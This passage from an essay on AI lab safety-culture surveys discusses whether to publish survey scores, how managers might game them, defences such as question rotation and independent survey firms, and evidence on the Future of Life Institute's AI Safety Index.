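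The dispute therefore mainly affects who has to study the effects of publication. On Shepard's view, a body that wants to publish culture scores can't call them valid for that purpose until it has studied those effects. On Popham's view, the survey's author can finish the validation without studying them and leave that to the publisher, who may never do it. Shepard's definition seems safer for a measure that regulators may soon use, though Popham's is cleaner.

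On either view, evidence that a lab collected while its results were confidential does not carry over to published results. After publication, the lab has to check again whether high-scoring teams report more planted problems and change more launches.

### Ways to protect a measure

The simplest defence is to keep the results confidential. If only an outside body and the team itself see a team's score, its manager gains little from making it look better. But a lab's executives will want to see the scores too, and may use them in reviews. And if a company shows its results to the Commission but not the public, it is still under pressure to make them look good to the Commission.

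Rotating the questions protects against coaching. Suppose coaching staff on an item raises its average score by one point. If the survey has 12 fixed items, managers can coach staff on all of them and raise the survey average by a full point. If an outside body instead draws 12 items at random from a bank of 60, coaching staff on 12 of the 60 covers an average of 12 × 12/60 = 2.4 items on the survey and raises its average by 0.2 points. Rotation doesn't stop managers from asking staff for good scores, and it makes comparisons over time harder. The lab would need to repeat a few items each time and check whether their scores rise faster than the rest.

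An outside body can keep the survey questions secret and protect respondents' identities, but the lab usually pays it. The experts who graded the Index worried that payment from developers limits the independence of external testers. A survey firm that hopes to be rehired the next year has the same problem. A multi-year contract signed by the board instead of management would help somewhat.

Using separate measures for learning and for accountability is probably the strongest of the four defences. Teams would learn from detailed survey results without being rewarded or punished for them. A board or regulator would judge the company on measures that are harder to fake, such as audits of launch decisions and the share of planted problems that staff report. Comparing the two sets of results also provides a check on each. If survey scores rise by half a standard deviation over two years while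 the share of planted problems that staff report stays flat, something other than culture has probably raised the scores.

The separation works only while people believe in it. If a chief executive cites a team's survey score when cutting its budget, other managers will treat the next survey as a test. The accountability measures also need protection from gaming, because a lab that rewards changed launches may start announcing early dates it never meant to keep.

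### The case for publication

Keeping results private also has drawbacks, because a lab can withhold survey results it dislikes, and outsiders then have to judge it by its reputation, its press releases and what former employees choose to say. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives several reasons for assessing companies in public. When one company makes a commitment, others find it harder to call that commitment impractical. Companies that care about recruits and regulators may improve to protect their reputation. Regulators, investors and customers can also see where the gaps are.

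There is some evidence that companies pay attention to the index. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, who has an obvious interest in saying so, told Axios that the questionnaire was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He also said that more than half of them now take part, after showing little or no interest at first. Anthropic has joined OpenAI in publishing a whistleblowing policy, but California's new law and a campaign by the AI Whistleblower Initiative also encouraged companies to do this.

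The grades have not stopped companies from retreating on safety, though. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approach danger thresholds. xAI answered the previous questionnaire but not this one, and its grade fell from D to F. Nobody can observe whether companies would have retreated further without the Index.

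A lab could address much of the case for publication without exposing its teams by publishing the survey's questions, the response rate, who ran it and the company-wide result, while keeping team scores confidential. It should promise to publish these details before anyone has seen the answers. If it then didn't publish the results, outsiders would have good reason to suspect they were bad.
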